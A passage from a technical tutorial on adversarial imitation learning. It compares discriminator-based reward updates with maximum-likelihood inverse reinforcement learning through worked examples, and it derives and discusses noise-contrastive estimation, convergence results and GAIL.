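or exactly half the likelihood gradient. In the example, a uniform sampler gives (0.133, −0.017, −0.117). The half has a simple origin. All the importance weights are equal, so the surrogate's second average runs over μ, and half of μ consists of demonstrations. These cancel half of the first average. Doubling the step size makes up for it.

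Goodfellow proved this in 2014, before the work connecting adversarial networks to inverse reinforcement learning. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had suggested fitting a rough model first and using it as the noise distribution. Goodfellow took the idea to its extreme and copied the model into the noise distribution before every step of learning, a procedure he named self-contrastive estimation. His model is normalised, so the gradient of the classifier's objective is

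E_p[∇log p_θ − ∇log(p_θ + q)] − E_q[∇log(p_θ + q)]

The copy q does not change when θ does, so ∇log(p_θ + q) is p_θ/(p_θ + q) times ∇log p_θ. After the differentiation one may use q = p_θ, and the fraction is 1/2. The last average becomes

½ Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = ½ Σ_τ ∇p_θ(τ) = ½ ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is ½E_p[∇log p_θ], half the likelihood gradient. In the version with a reward and a separate Ẑ, the average over policy samples does not vanish. It supplies the gradient of log Z_θ, which a normalised model already contains in ∇log p_θ.

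The gradient has to be computed before substituting q = p_θ, because substituting first makes D the constant 1/2 and the gradient zero. Goodfellow warns against this mistake and adds that "while the gradients are equivalent, the objective functions are not". Maximum likelihood maximizes one fixed function, whereas self-contrastive estimation constructs a new function at every step, each with the value −2 log 2 at the point where the step begins. As the model in the example improves from uniform to a perfect fit, the average log-likelihood rises from −1.10 to −0.90, but the classification loss at the start of each step is always 1.39, so it does not measure progress here. Adversarial training also reaches a loss of 1.39 when the policy has matched the expert, so that value alone does not show that the reward is right.

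#### An error in the normaliser

Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, give a shorter proof that leaves the normaliser free, so it also gives the gradient when Ẑ is wrong. If q = p_θ but Ẑ ≠ Z_θ, the logit is log Z_θ − log Ẑ for every trajectory. D is then a constant d, and the gradient is

(1 − d) E_p[∇r_θ] − d E_{p_θ}[∇r_θ]

With Ẑ = 1.5 in the example, d is 2/3 and the gradient is (−0.022, −0.122, −0.189). It lowers even A's reward, although A is the most common trajectory in the demonstrations. With Ẑ = 6, d is 1/3 and the gradient is (0.289, 0.089, −0.044).

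The error in Ẑ does little harm in this example. Subtracting the average of its three components from the first of these gradients leaves (0.089, −0.011, −0.078), a third of the likelihood gradient. The subtracted part lowers all rewards by the same amount, which does not change p_θ. The commuter's one-parameter model cannot shift all rewards equally, so an error in Ẑ distorts its penalty for delay.

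A very flexible model may not need a separate normaliser. Mnih and Teh trained language models that predict the next word from the preceding ones, where every context has its own normalising constant. They first learned these constants, then found that fixing them all at 1 did not hurt performance. They believe their model had enough free parameters to become approximately normalised on its own.

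#### The match holds only on average

Real training uses a limited number of samples, and *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cautions that equal average gradients do not guarantee equal efficiency, because the noise-contrastive gradient may have a larger variance. In the example, the gradient for A's reward has a variance of 0.46 with one demonstration and one policy sample, when the step is doubled to remove the factor of one half. A likelihood gradient that uses one demonstration and computes the model's average exactly has a variance of 0.24.

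Exact sampling from p_θ is also infeasible in most problems. Gutmann and colleagues note that one may keep using samples from an older model for several updates. This is ordinary noise-contrastive estimation, which is still a valid way to estimate θ, but the updates no longer follow the likelihood gradient. Adversarial imitation falls between exact sampling and this approach, because the policy keeps moving towards p_θ but must adapt again whenever the reward changes.

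*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) uses a related arrangement to improve pretrained image generators. A frozen copy of the generator supplies the negative examples, and the ratio of the trainable model's density to the copy's defines the classifier. The two models start out identical, so the expected first update is half a likelihood step. As the trainable model moves away from the copy, its updates stop matching likelihood steps, but with unlimited capacity the optimum is still the data distribution.

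### Many policy samples for each demonstration

There is another way to approach the likelihood gradient, and it works with a poor sampler. Suppose the classifier sees k policy samples for every demonstration. Its output should then be φ/(φ + kq), and the gradient keeps the form Σ(p − φ)(1 − D)∇r_θ, with

1 − D = kq / (φ + kq)

As k grows, this weight approaches 1 for every trajectory the sampler can produce. The best Ẑ also approaches Z_θ, because with equal weights the entries p − φ must sum to zero. Both differences from the likelihood gradient therefore disappear. The numbers below are for the sampler that produces C 80% of the time.

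| Policy samples per demonstration | Ẑ | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.100 | 0.014 | −0.114 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 0.217 | −0.011 | −0.206 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 0.260 | −0.030 | −0.230 |
| Exact likelihood | 3.00 | 0.267 | −0.033 | −0.233 |

B's sign is correct with five or more samples per demonstration. The limit has no factor of one half because the demonstrations' share of the mixture goes to zero.

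Mnih and Teh tested the effect of k, the number of noise words per observed word, using about 930,000 words of training text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Maximum likelihood reached 163.5 after 21 hours of training. Noise-contrastive estimation took 1.5 hours. With noise words drawn according to overall word frequencies, it reached 192.5 at k = 1, 172.6 at k = 5, 163.1 at k = 25 and 159.1 at k = 100. Noise drawn uniformly from the vocabulary did much worse at k = 1, reaching 291.0, but the gap between the two kinds of noise narrowed from almost 100 points to 14 at k = 100. This fits the theory, in which the choice of sampler matters less as k grows. The large-k limit cannot explain why noise-contrastive estimation with k = 100 beat maximum likelihood, so that difference presumably comes from some other aspect of training.

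They also tried to train the same models with ordinary importance sampling, but training diverged in almost every run. Each time, the cause was a few extremely large weights that appeared once the model had moved away from the noise distribution. Noise-contrastive weights stay below 1, so the factor that separates the discriminator gradient from the likelihood gradient also keeps training stable.

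*"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) obtains the same limit by increasing a parameter M that sets the magnitude of the noise, where M = 1 gives the ordinary method. It checks this for values of M up to 1,000, using Gaussian distributions with an unknown mean, for which both gradients have exact formulas.

Sampling takes more effort in imitation learning than in next-word prediction, where drawing a noise word takes almost no compute. Each policy sample may be a full robot run or a complete response from a large language model. And no practical value of k will bring the weight close to 1 for trajectories that the policy almost never produces.

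### A model that already fits the demonstrations

If p_θ = p, the likelihood gradient is zero because every term p − p_θ is zero. The best Ẑ is then Z_θ, so φ also equals p and the discriminator gradient is zero too. This holds for any sampler that can produce every trajectory in the demonstrations. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) proves the corresponding result for a family of classification losses that includes the logistic loss.

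In the example, rewards of log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1 fit the demonstrations perfectly. Against the sampler that favours C, the discriminator outputs 0.86, 0.75 and 0.11, so it separates demonstrations from policy samples fairly well even though the reward needs no further change. At the start of a self-contrastive step, the classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, though the reward may be badly wrong. The discriminator's accuracy measures how far the policy is from the model and the demonstrations, and is a poor guide to whether the reward has converged.

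At the correct reward, both gradients are zero only on average, so estimates from a finite batch fluctuate around zero. When no θ reproduces p exactly, the two gradients usually vanish at different rewards, and the reward learned by the discriminator then depends on the choice of fixed sampler.

If the reward is flexible enough and the sampler covers the demonstrations, maximum likelihood and the classifier thus lead to the same final reward, even though their gradients differ during training. This is a weaker property than equal gradients, but it may be what matters to someone who only wants the final reward.

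### What papers mean by equivalence

Papers differ in how strongly they state the result. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, says that the adversarial process "corresponds exactly to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning". For the reward update, this is true of the surrogate. It is also true of the likelihood gradient, up to a factor of one half, if the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the same framework an efficient sampling-based approximation to the maximum-entropy method, which describes most of a training run better.

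The same ambiguity applies to classifiers that judge single steps instead of whole trajectories. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the best-known of these, derives its discriminator gradient and states that it matches the maximum-entropy one. Gleave and Toyer prove a match for that classifier, again with a factor of one half, but they assume that the learned score is already the soft advantage for some reward and that the policy is optimal for that reward. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) states its own version under the same assumption. Gleave and Toyer add that nothing guarantees the assumption holds during training, so their theorem does not prove convergence, though they think it helps explain why the method often works well.

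Kang separates the conditions most clearly. In his account of the single-step case, one condition makes the discriminator gradient equal to an importance-sampled gradient that uses a local, policy-based density in place of the model's. This gradient equals the true likelihood gradient only under the stronger condition that the local density equals the model's distribution.

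## What happens when the policy or the reward model falls short?

With a flexible enough reward model, maximum likelihood and classification end at the same reward, whichever sampler supplies the negative examples. Most reward models aren't that flexible: a few features can't reproduce every habit of a commuter, and even a large neural network has to score some trajectories alike. The sampler then affects the final reward as well as the intermediate ones. The policy usually falls short too, because each change in the reward changes the soft-optimal policy, and training typically updates the reward again before the policy has adapted.

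### A reward model that cannot fit the demonstrations

A reward model that can only assign θ to trajectory A and zero to B and C cannot fit the earlier three-trajectory example exactly, where p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It has to give B and C the same probability, although B is three times as common as C. Maximum likelihood can match only A's frequency. Setting e^θ / (e^θ + 2) = 0.6 gives θ = log 3, about 1.10, and a model distribution of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

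The classifier has two adjustable numbers, θ and Ẑ, so it can fit one density to A and another, b = 1/Ẑ, to both B and C. The best density for A is exactly 0.6. The best b satisfies

(0.3 − b)(1 − D(B)) + (0.1 − b)(1 − D(C)) = 0

which makes it a weighted average of the two true frequencies, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal weights would give 0.2, the maximum-likelihood value. Against the sampler q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the weights are 0.38 for B and 0.83 for C, because the sampler produces C far more often. The average falls to 0.163, and θ = log(0.6 / 0.163), about 1.30. A model with this reward would produce A 65% of the time, although A makes up 60% of the demonstrations.

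| Sampler (A, B, C) | Density fitted to B and C | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.163 | 1.30 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.200 | 1.10 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.245 | 0.90 |

More extreme samplers can push θ anywhere between log 2 (0.69) and log 6 (1.79). More demonstrations would not help, since these values assume unlimited data. The classifier fits best where the sampler puts its samples. That may suit someone who only wants to correct the policy, but it's a defect when measuring the expert's preferences.

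### A policy that catches up with the reward

A fully adapted policy removes the problem. Suppose training reaches a point where neither the reward nor the policy has any reason to change, and the policy there is soft-optimal, so that q = p_θ. The discriminator's output is then the same for every trajectory, and the factor 1 − D drops out of both stationarity conditions. The condition for Ẑ becomes Σ(p − φ) = 0, so φ adds up to one and Ẑ = Z_θ. The condition for θ becomes

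Σ_τ (p(τ) − p_θ(τ)) ∇r_θ(τ) = 0

which is the condition for a stationary point of the likelihood. If the reward is linear in its features, the log-likelihood is concave and any such point is its maximum. With a neural network, it could be a poor local optimum, as it could under maximum likelihood itself.

In the example, one complete policy update is enough to correct θ. B and C have equal rewards, so every soft-optimal policy produces them equally often, and refitting the classifier gives θ = log 3 ≈ 1.10 whatever the previous θ was. Richer reward models generally need several rounds. An incomplete policy update leaves part of the error. For example, if the policy only reaches an equal mixture of the original sampler and p_θ, θ converges to 1.23.

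Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, used frozen copies of the model as the noise and tested how the interval between copies affects the results. Longer intervals leave the sampler more out of date. In image experiments, shorter intervals produced better samples. This agrees with the theory, although image quality is only an indirect measure of how well the model fits.

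### More weight on the policy's samples

The other remedy is to use many policy samples per demonstration, which restores the likelihood gradient even if the sampler never adapts. In the one-parameter model, ten samples per demonstration reduce the fitted θ from 1.30 to 1.14, and a hundred reduce it to 1.10.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, obtain the same effect by multiplying the noise term of the loss by their noise magnitude M. The objective becomes

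E_p[log D] + M · E_q[log(1 − D)], with D = φ / (φ + Mq)

This requires almost no extra resources, because it doesn't need more samples. With n samples from each distribution, the squared bias of the gradient, relative to the likelihood gradient, shrinks as 1/M², but its variance can grow as M²/n. Yu and colleagues therefore expect the best M to be at most c√n, for a constant c between 1 and 10. Their experiments show the U-shaped error curve that this trade-off implies.

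Increasing M is no substitute for drawing more policy samples. A sampler that chooses A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each introduces no bias in the one-parameter model, because it treats B and C alike. With n demonstrations and n policy samples, the fitted θ has a variance of about 15.3/n, compared with 4.2/n for exact maximum likelihood. Multiplying the noise term by ten doesn't change the variance, because M cancels from the estimate. Drawing ten times as many policy samples reduces it to 5.3/n.

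DxMI is an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns a reward from real images and treats the steps of a diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into an image, as the actions of a policy. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced DxMI's reward update with their classification loss and measured the Fréchet inception distance, a score of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better.

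| Reward update | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | ImageNet 64×64, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original DxMI | 3.19 | 2.68 |
| Classification, M = 1 | 3.93 | 2.69 |
| Classification, M = 100 | 2.99 | 2.23 |

With M = 1, classification scored worse than the original update on CIFAR-10 and about the same on ImageNet. With M = 100, it scored better on both. The method's penalty on large log-ratios can bias the gradient. The scores measure the sampler's images, so they do not establish that the learned reward is more accurate.

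### When the classifier separates the two sets too easily

A weight of M = 100 makes little difference if the policy is very far from the expert. Suppose a demonstration's fitted density is e^20 times its density under the policy, which is a modest gap for a trajectory with hundreds of steps. Its factor 1 − D is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If its reward were five units too low, its loss would rise by less than 10⁻⁶. With M = 100, the factor is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and raising it to one half would require an M of almost 500 million.

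The policy's samples are no more informative, because D is close to zero on them. The classifier is nearly always right, so the loss is nearly zero even though the reward may be badly wrong. Yu and colleagues use the existing term "density chasm" for this situation, and say it arises when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions exceeds some tens of nats (units of natural logarithm). Goodfellow says that in practice, models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly.

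One remedy is to place several intermediate distributions between the noise and the data, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated density ratios. Neighbouring distributions overlap more than the noise and the data do, so each classifier has a harder task and a larger gradient. For a model of face images with 512 latent dimensions, Yu and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 118.8 with ordinary noise-contrastive estimation, 101.7 with M = 100, and 95.7 with M = 100 and three stages. In many dimensions, this approach may need many stages, each of which adds computation.

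Behavioural cloning can also narrow the gap before adversarial training starts. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's actions, which gives an initial sampler that produces roughly plausible trajectories. The classifier then has to distinguish trajectories by finer differences, and its gradient carries more information about the reward.

### How many demonstrations does the reward need?

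So far we have assumed unlimited demonstrations. With n demonstrations, even exact maximum likelihood estimates the one-parameter reward with a standard error of about 2.04/√n. At n = 100 this is 0.20, as large as the shift from 1.10 to 1.30 that the poor sampler caused. At n = 10,000 it is 0.02, a tenth of that shift. As the dataset grows, the error from a poor sampler therefore matters more relative to the standard error.

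A very flexible reward model can also overfit a small set of demonstrations. There is a 35% chance that ten demonstrations include no example of C. If they include none and C has its own reward parameter, maximum likelihood lowers C's reward without limit. Training the classifier has the same effect, because every example of C in its training data comes from the policy. The equivalence between the methods does not prevent this, and the usual remedy is to penalise large rewards or restrict the model to fewer features.

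*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are linear in d features. It uses the min–max form of the problem, which looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable reward plus entropy. In a deterministic environment, this form has the same solution as maximum likelihood, even on a finite dataset. The main theorem bounds the squared error in θ (weighted by the curvature of the loss) and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. Both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had a rate of 1/√n, under which reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many.

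The theorem also covers reward classes that cannot represent the expert, in which case the parameter estimate converges at the same rate to the best reward in the class. When the class contains the expert's reward and the dynamics are deterministic, a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the parameters. These results assume that the loss is minimised exactly and that the policy is soft-optimal for every candidate reward, so they leave out the errors that a lagging sampler adds.

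Using a limited number of policy samples adds another bias. As Olmin and colleagues point out, an importance-sampling estimate of Z_θ can be unbiased while the gradient of its logarithm is biased. Ranking noise-contrastive estimation, which includes the demonstration among the weighted samples, does better near the end of training. This method's estimate of ∇ log Z_θ would be unbiased with even one noise sample if the demonstration came from the model. Real demonstrations come from the expert, so the bias fades only as the model approaches the expert's behaviour, whereas plain importance sampling remains biased even then.

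### The econometric result on choosing moments

Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that standard econometric models of sequential choice give the same softmax action probabilities as soft-optimal policies. When the likelihood of such a model is too hard to compute, economists often use the simulated method of moments. They simulate behaviour from the model and adjust its parameters until chosen averages, called moments, match those in the data. Using too few moments discards information, while using too many makes the estimates unstable.

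Adversarial training can make this choice automatically. In *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) adjust a simulation model to make its output as hard as possible to distinguish from real data, even with the best available classifier. If the classifier is a logistic regression on a fixed set of moments, the method is equivalent in large samples to the simulated method of moments with the best possible weights. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) shows that restricting the discriminator to weighted combinations of K moments turns adversarial training into the generalised method of moments, with an error of order √(K/n).

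With a sufficiently rich classifier and a correctly specified model, Kaji and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes as precise as maximum likelihood, apart from the noise in the simulated data. Its variance is 1 + n/m times the maximum-likelihood variance, where m is the number of simulated observations. The reason is visible close to the true parameters θ₀, where the best classifier's logit is approximately

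log p_{θ₀}(x) − log p_θ(x) ≈ (θ₀ − θ) · ∇ log p_θ(x)

The classifier thus compares the averages of ∇ log p_θ, the quantity that maximum likelihood sets to zero, and no one has to choose this quantity in advance.

In a simulation with 200 real and 200 synthetic observations, Kaji and colleagues estimated the centre of a logistic distribution, using powers of the observations (x, x², x³ and so on) as moments. With eleven moments, the standard error of the optimally weighted method of moments was eight times that of maximum likelihood, and the standard error of the adversarial estimate was three times that of maximum likelihood. With seven moments, the adversarial estimate was as precise as maximum likelihood. They also applied the adversarial method to a model of saving in old age and found that the wish to leave a bequest was an important motive at all levels of wealth.

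This efficiency result does not transfer directly to reward learning, because Kaji and colleagues estimate the generator. When the model is misspecified, their estimate converges to the parameters that minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, while maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. In the one-parameter example, minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives θ = 1.17, while maximum likelihood and a reward classifier with a fully adapted policy both give 1.10. In one of Kaji and colleagues' own misspecified examples, the two targets were 1.744 and 1.740, so the difference can be negligible.

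### Do the alternating updates converge?

With a fixed sampler and linear rewards, fitting the classifier is a logistic regression, whose loss is convex. Yu and colleagues prove that for models of this kind, with a large enough M, a normalised gradient method gets within any distance δ of the true parameters in a number of steps proportional to κ³/δ², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the likelihood. Ordinary noise-contrastive estimation can have a far worse-conditioned loss if the noise is unlike the data.

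The harder case is when the sampler changes during training. If the reward model can fit the demonstrations exactly, the log q term keeps the optimal reward fixed as the policy changes. With unlimited data and a complete reward update, the reward would be correct after the first round, and training the policy would then be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. Real training makes small, noisy updates to both the policy and the reward model, so the log q term removes one reason for cycling but does not guarantee convergence.

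Goodfellow explains that the convergence proof for adversarial networks treats the generator's distribution and the classifier as arbitrary functions, which makes the problem convex. With neural networks, the problem is not convex in the parameters. The generator should reduce the loss it would face from the best possible classifier, but each step uses the current classifier, which gives only a lower bound on that loss. A step may loosen the bound without reducing the loss itself, and training may oscillate. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) states the usual guarantee for imitation, that the policy's distribution over states and actions ends up matching the expert's, assuming the discriminator reaches its optimum at every iteration.

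Recent theory drops that assumption by using no-regret updates, which choose a reward in each of K rounds and keep the total loss close to that of the best single reward in hindsight. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) combines these reward updates with a learned model of the environment. The total excess loss from the reward updates grows as √K, so the average per round shrinks as 1/√K.

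*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) splits the bound on the imitation gap, the difference in performance between expert and learner, into a policy error and a reward error. Behavioural cloning reduces the policy error, but the reward model starts untrained, so its error dominates the early rounds. This would explain why pretraining the policy alone often brings little improvement.

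*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for alternating updates. In each round, the algorithm uses all past experience to compute a policy for the current reward, runs that policy for one episode, and adjusts the reward using the demonstrations and the new trajectory. One penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and another, on squared rewards, limits how far a few samples can move the reward. With K episodes and N demonstrations, the remaining gap is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. To reach a gap of ε, the algorithm needs about 1/ε episodes and demonstrations, while earlier methods for equally general problems needed about 1/ε².

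However, the faster rate applies to a different objective. Zhou and colleagues measure the gap with both penalties included, and the penalty on squared rewards moves the solution away from the maximum-likelihood reward. Their reward update uses differences in average reward instead of a logistic loss containing log q. The guarantee also describes a policy picked at random from all K rounds, whereas practitioners usually keep the last one. None of these convergence theorems covers the classifier of Finn and colleagues when it is trained against a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward.

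## Does the policy's update match as well?

The two reward gradients agree only when the policy is optimal for the current reward under the maximum-entropy objective. The policy's update can match without this condition. If the discriminator contains log q and the policy is trained with a particular loss, the policy follows the maximum-entropy objective for the current reward, however poor that reward is. Other common losses, including the one GAIL uses, give the policy a different objective.

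### The policy-loss identity

Finn and colleagues give the policy the loss E_q[log(1 − D) − log D], which is minus the average logit over the policy's own samples. Since the logit is r_θ − log Ẑ − log q,

E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[log q(τ) − r_θ(τ)] + log Ẑ

The average of log q is minus the policy's entropy, so a policy that minimises this loss maximises expected reward plus entropy. That is the objective of the soft-optimal policy. Substituting r_θ = log p_θ + log Z_θ gives

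E_q[log q − r_θ] + log Ẑ = KL(q‖p_θ) + log Ẑ − log Z_θ

where KL(q‖p_θ) = E_q[log q − log p_θ] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the model. The last two terms don't depend on the policy. The identity therefore holds for every θ, every q and every Ẑ, and it does not require a well-trained discriminator. An error in Ẑ shifts the reward of every trajectory by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

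The logit contains log q, which changes with the policy, but a reinforcement learning step usually treats the logit as a fixed reward. Differentiating through log q would add the term E_q[∇log q] = Σ_τ ∇q(τ), which is zero because probabilities sum to one, so both calculations give the same gradient. They agree for one step only. A policy that kept optimising a frozen logit would end up producing only the trajectory with the highest logit, whereas recomputing log q after each step leads to p_θ.

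The identity relates the policy to the model, and the model may be wrong. At θ = 0, the model of the commuter gives each route a probability of one third. A policy that minimised its loss perfectly would then take the back streets on a third of its drives, while the commuter takes them on only a fifth.

### What do the other two losses minimise?

The loss above is the sum of two standard policy losses. The first is the minimax loss, E_q[log(1 − D)], which sets the policy directly against the discriminator. The second is E_q[−log D]. Both hold D fixed during the policy's step.

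Suppose Ẑ = Z_θ, so that D = p_θ / (p_θ + q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS(p_θ, q), is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from p_θ and from q to their equal mixture. The derivative of 2JS(p_θ, q) with respect to q(τ) is log(q / (p_θ + q)) + log 2, or log(1 − D) plus a constant. A minimax step therefore follows the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Subtracting this from the combined loss shows that a −log D step follows the gradient of

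KL(q‖p_θ) − 2JS(p_θ, q)

This difference is never negative and is zero only when q = p_θ. A policy that can represent p_θ therefore has the same optimum under all three losses but reaches it by different steps. The table gives the reward each loss assigns to the commuter's routes, with θ = 0.35 and the sampler that favours the back streets.

| Route | Model p_θ | Sampler q | Logit | −log(1 − D) | log D |
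|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.35 | −0.30 |
| Main road | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| Back streets | 0.14 | 0.50 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.50 |

Only differences in loss between routes affect the policy. Under the minimax loss, the larger difference is between the motorway and the main road, so the update mostly moves the policy towards the motorway, which it underuses. With log D, the larger difference is between the main road and the back streets, so the update mostly moves the policy away from the back streets, which it overuses.

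The choice of reward matters more when the classifier separates the two sets easily. If one policy trajectory has a logit of −20 and another has −15, the second is clearly better. Their minimax rewards are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, which are almost indistinguishable, while the logit and log D both preserve the five-unit difference.

### Covering and concentrating

Reward learning and policy training minimise divergences in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood fits the reward by minimising the forward divergence, KL(p‖p_θ), from the demonstrations to the model. Policy training minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p_θ), from the policy to the model. When neither divergence can reach zero, the direction affects which errors are penalised most. The forward divergence is very large if the model almost never produces behaviour found in the demonstrations, while the reverse divergence is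 very large if the policy often produces behaviour to which the model assigns almost no probability.

Suppose drivers pass a bollard in the middle of a wide road. Half of them pass about 2 metres to the left and half about 2 metres to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on each side. The policy can only draw its position from a single normal distribution. If the reward model has learned the demonstrations perfectly, so that p_θ = p, the divergences for two candidate policies are:

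| Policy | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | JS(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the bollard, standard deviation 2.06 m | 0.72 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| Centred 2 m to the right, standard deviation 0.5 m | 15.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The broad policy has the same mean and variance as the demonstrations, so it has the lowest forward divergence of any single normal distribution. But it comes within half a metre of the bollard's centre on 19% of drives, compared with about 0.1% of the demonstrations. The reverse divergence is lower for the policy that always passes on the right, which leaves out half of the drivers' behaviour but rarely hits anything.

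Behavioural cloning fits the policy by maximum likelihood and so has the first problem. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can avoid it without a more flexible policy, provided that the reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model only has to score trajectories, and a flexible scoring function is usually easier to design than an equally flexible policy that can generate samples. If the reward were only a quadratic function of position, p_θ would itself be a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood would then choose the broad distribution, and the policy would match it exactly and drive into the bollard.

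Concentrating on one side also impairs reward learning. Once the policy always passes on the right, the classifier separates the left-hand group so easily that training barely corrects the reward there. A good importance sampler should cover everything that is probable under the model, but with the reverse divergence, a limited policy can leave out half of it.

### Why can't the policy follow the likelihood gradient?

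Adversarial training can give the reward a likelihood gradient, as in self-contrastive estimation, where the learned model is inside the discriminator. Goodfellow asked whether it could do the same for the generator. Any step that lowers E_q[f(τ)], with f held fixed, has the gradient

Σ_τ f(τ) q(τ) ∇log q(τ)

Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood would instead mean minimizing −E_p[log q], whose gradient is −Σ_τ p(τ) ∇log q(τ). The two gradients agree if f(τ) = −p(τ)/q(τ), up to a constant. With the best possible discriminator, p/q = e^ℓ, where ℓ is the logit, so f would have to be −e^ℓ. The minimax loss uses a different function, log(1 − D) = −log(1 + e^ℓ).

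Goodfellow states broadly that no choice of discriminator network can make the generator's expected gradient match maximum likelihood, but his proof covers only a discriminator that has reached its optimum in the classification game. A discriminator set by hand to output D = 1 − exp(−p/q) would make the gradients match. Training on the logistic loss never leads to that function, which equals 0.63 where p = q, while the trained classifier outputs 0.5 there.

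One can compute e^ℓ from an ordinary discriminator and use it as the policy's reward, but the estimates are very noisy, as in importance sampling with a poor sampler. If the policy takes the motorway on 1% of drives and splits the rest evenly between the other two routes, p/q is 50 for the motorway and below 1 for the others.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at a classifier from a different problem. They asked which policy results from learning a cost by maximum-entropy methods and then optimising it, and whether they could find that policy without learning the cost.

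Their argument uses state–action frequencies. Let ρ_π(s, a) be how often policy π visits state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted. The expected cost of a policy is Σ ρ_π(s, a)c(s, a), and each possible set of frequencies belongs to exactly one policy. They write inverse reinforcement learning as

max_c { −ψ(c) + min_π [E_π[c] − H(π)] − E_E[c] }

Here E_E is an average over the expert's behaviour, H(π) is the entropy of the policy's action choices, and ψ is a convex penalty on costs. The inner minimum is the usual reinforcement learning problem.

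The expression is convex in the frequencies and concave in the cost, so one may swap the minimum and the maximum:

min_π { −H(π) + max_c [Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ψ(c)] }

The inner maximum is the convex conjugate of ψ, and it measures how far the policy's frequencies are from the expert's. So learning a cost and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as matching the frequencies directly. Each penalty gives a different measure of mismatch.

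With a constant penalty, the inner maximum is infinite unless the frequencies match exactly. The costs are then the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. An exact match is a bad goal with limited data, because the policy could never do anything missing from the recordings. Restricting the costs to linear functions of a few features, with bounded weights, gives the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. That method can handle large problems, but it may fail to imitate the expert if no such cost explains the expert's behaviour.

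GAIL allows any negative cost and uses the penalty

ψ(c) = E_E[−c − log(1 − e^c)]

which is large when the expert's actions have costs near zero. Inserting it into the inner maximum, the contribution of one state–action pair is

(ρ_π − ρ_E)c + ρ_E c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c)

Now write c = log(1 − D). The contribution becomes ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D, which is the classifier's log-likelihood. Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their cost appears as log D. The best classifier is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). After rescaling the frequencies to add up to one, the maximum is 2JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − log 4. GAIL therefore minimises

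2JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets the weight on entropy. In practice, the algorithm alternates a gradient step on an unrestricted neural classifier with a small policy step on the cost log(1 − D). This is the minimax loss, applied to single state–action pairs and without log q in the logit.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. When controlling a humanoid body, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts from the true reward did.

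### Does GAIL optimise a maximum-entropy cost?

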